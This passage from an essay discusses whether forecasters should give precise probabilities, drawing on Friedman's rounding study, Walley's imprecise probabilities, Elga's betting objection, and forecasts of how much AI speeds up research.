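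In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues tested whether rounding makes forecasts less accurate, using 888,328 forecasts about world politics. They rounded people's numerical forecasts to the coarser levels that common verbal expressions represent, including those recommended to American intelligence analysts, and scored them again. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. Neither extreme probabilities nor questions about the near future explained the result. So the small differences between people's numbers contained information, even on a subject as messy as foreign policy.

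All those forecasts eventually had a right answer, so Friedman and colleagues could measure how much accuracy the forecasts lost when rounded. With AI's share of progress, part of the uncertainty is about which question someone is asking. In the earlier example of the invented company, AI's share was 60% if the tools disappeared tomorrow and 20% if they had stayed at last year's level. A forecaster who averages these and says 40% describes neither case, and more research on the company wouldn't make the 40% more accurate.

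Surveys about future AI have the same difficulty. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Averaging the two would give a date in the 2080s, which is not a forecast for either milestone. It is more useful to report each date with its definition.

Some philosophers and statisticians go further and allow *imprecise probabilities*, in which a person's belief is a range, such as 10% to 80%, with no best value inside it. Peter Walley developed a detailed theory of these in 1991. A person can give a narrow range for a coin she has tossed a thousand times and a wide one for an event she knows almost nothing about, even if she would say 50% for both when pressed.

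The philosopher Adam Elga objected in 2010 that holding a range of probabilities for a claim leads to bad decisions. Suppose someone's range is 10% to 80%. One bet loses her $10 if the claim is true and wins her $15 if it is false. A second bet reverses these payoffs. The first bet has an expected loss of $5 at 80%, and the second has an expected loss of $7.50 at 10%. If she accepts only bets that have an expected gain across the whole range, she may turn down both, although taking both would certainly have earned her $5.

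Elga's argument works well for a claim that is definitely true or false. But if the claim is that AI has doubled a company's pace, and nobody has said what "without AI" means, there may be no fact that could settle either bet. A forecaster then has a good reason to refuse to give a single probability. Once someone specifies the comparison, that reason no longer applies, and a forecaster who still answers "between 10% and 80%" is withholding information that Friedman's results suggest would be useful.

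A rough number also lets forecasters draw more specific conclusions than a verbal description does. AI 2027 has carried a warning since December 2025 that its forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, which its authors consider unavoidable because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from. METR called its 80% a guess too. But if METR had written only "a majority", Lifland and colleagues could have concluded only that AI was making Anthropic between 1.33 and 2 times as fast. With the 80%, they could calculate 1.7 and say which part of their forecast would change if METR was wrong.
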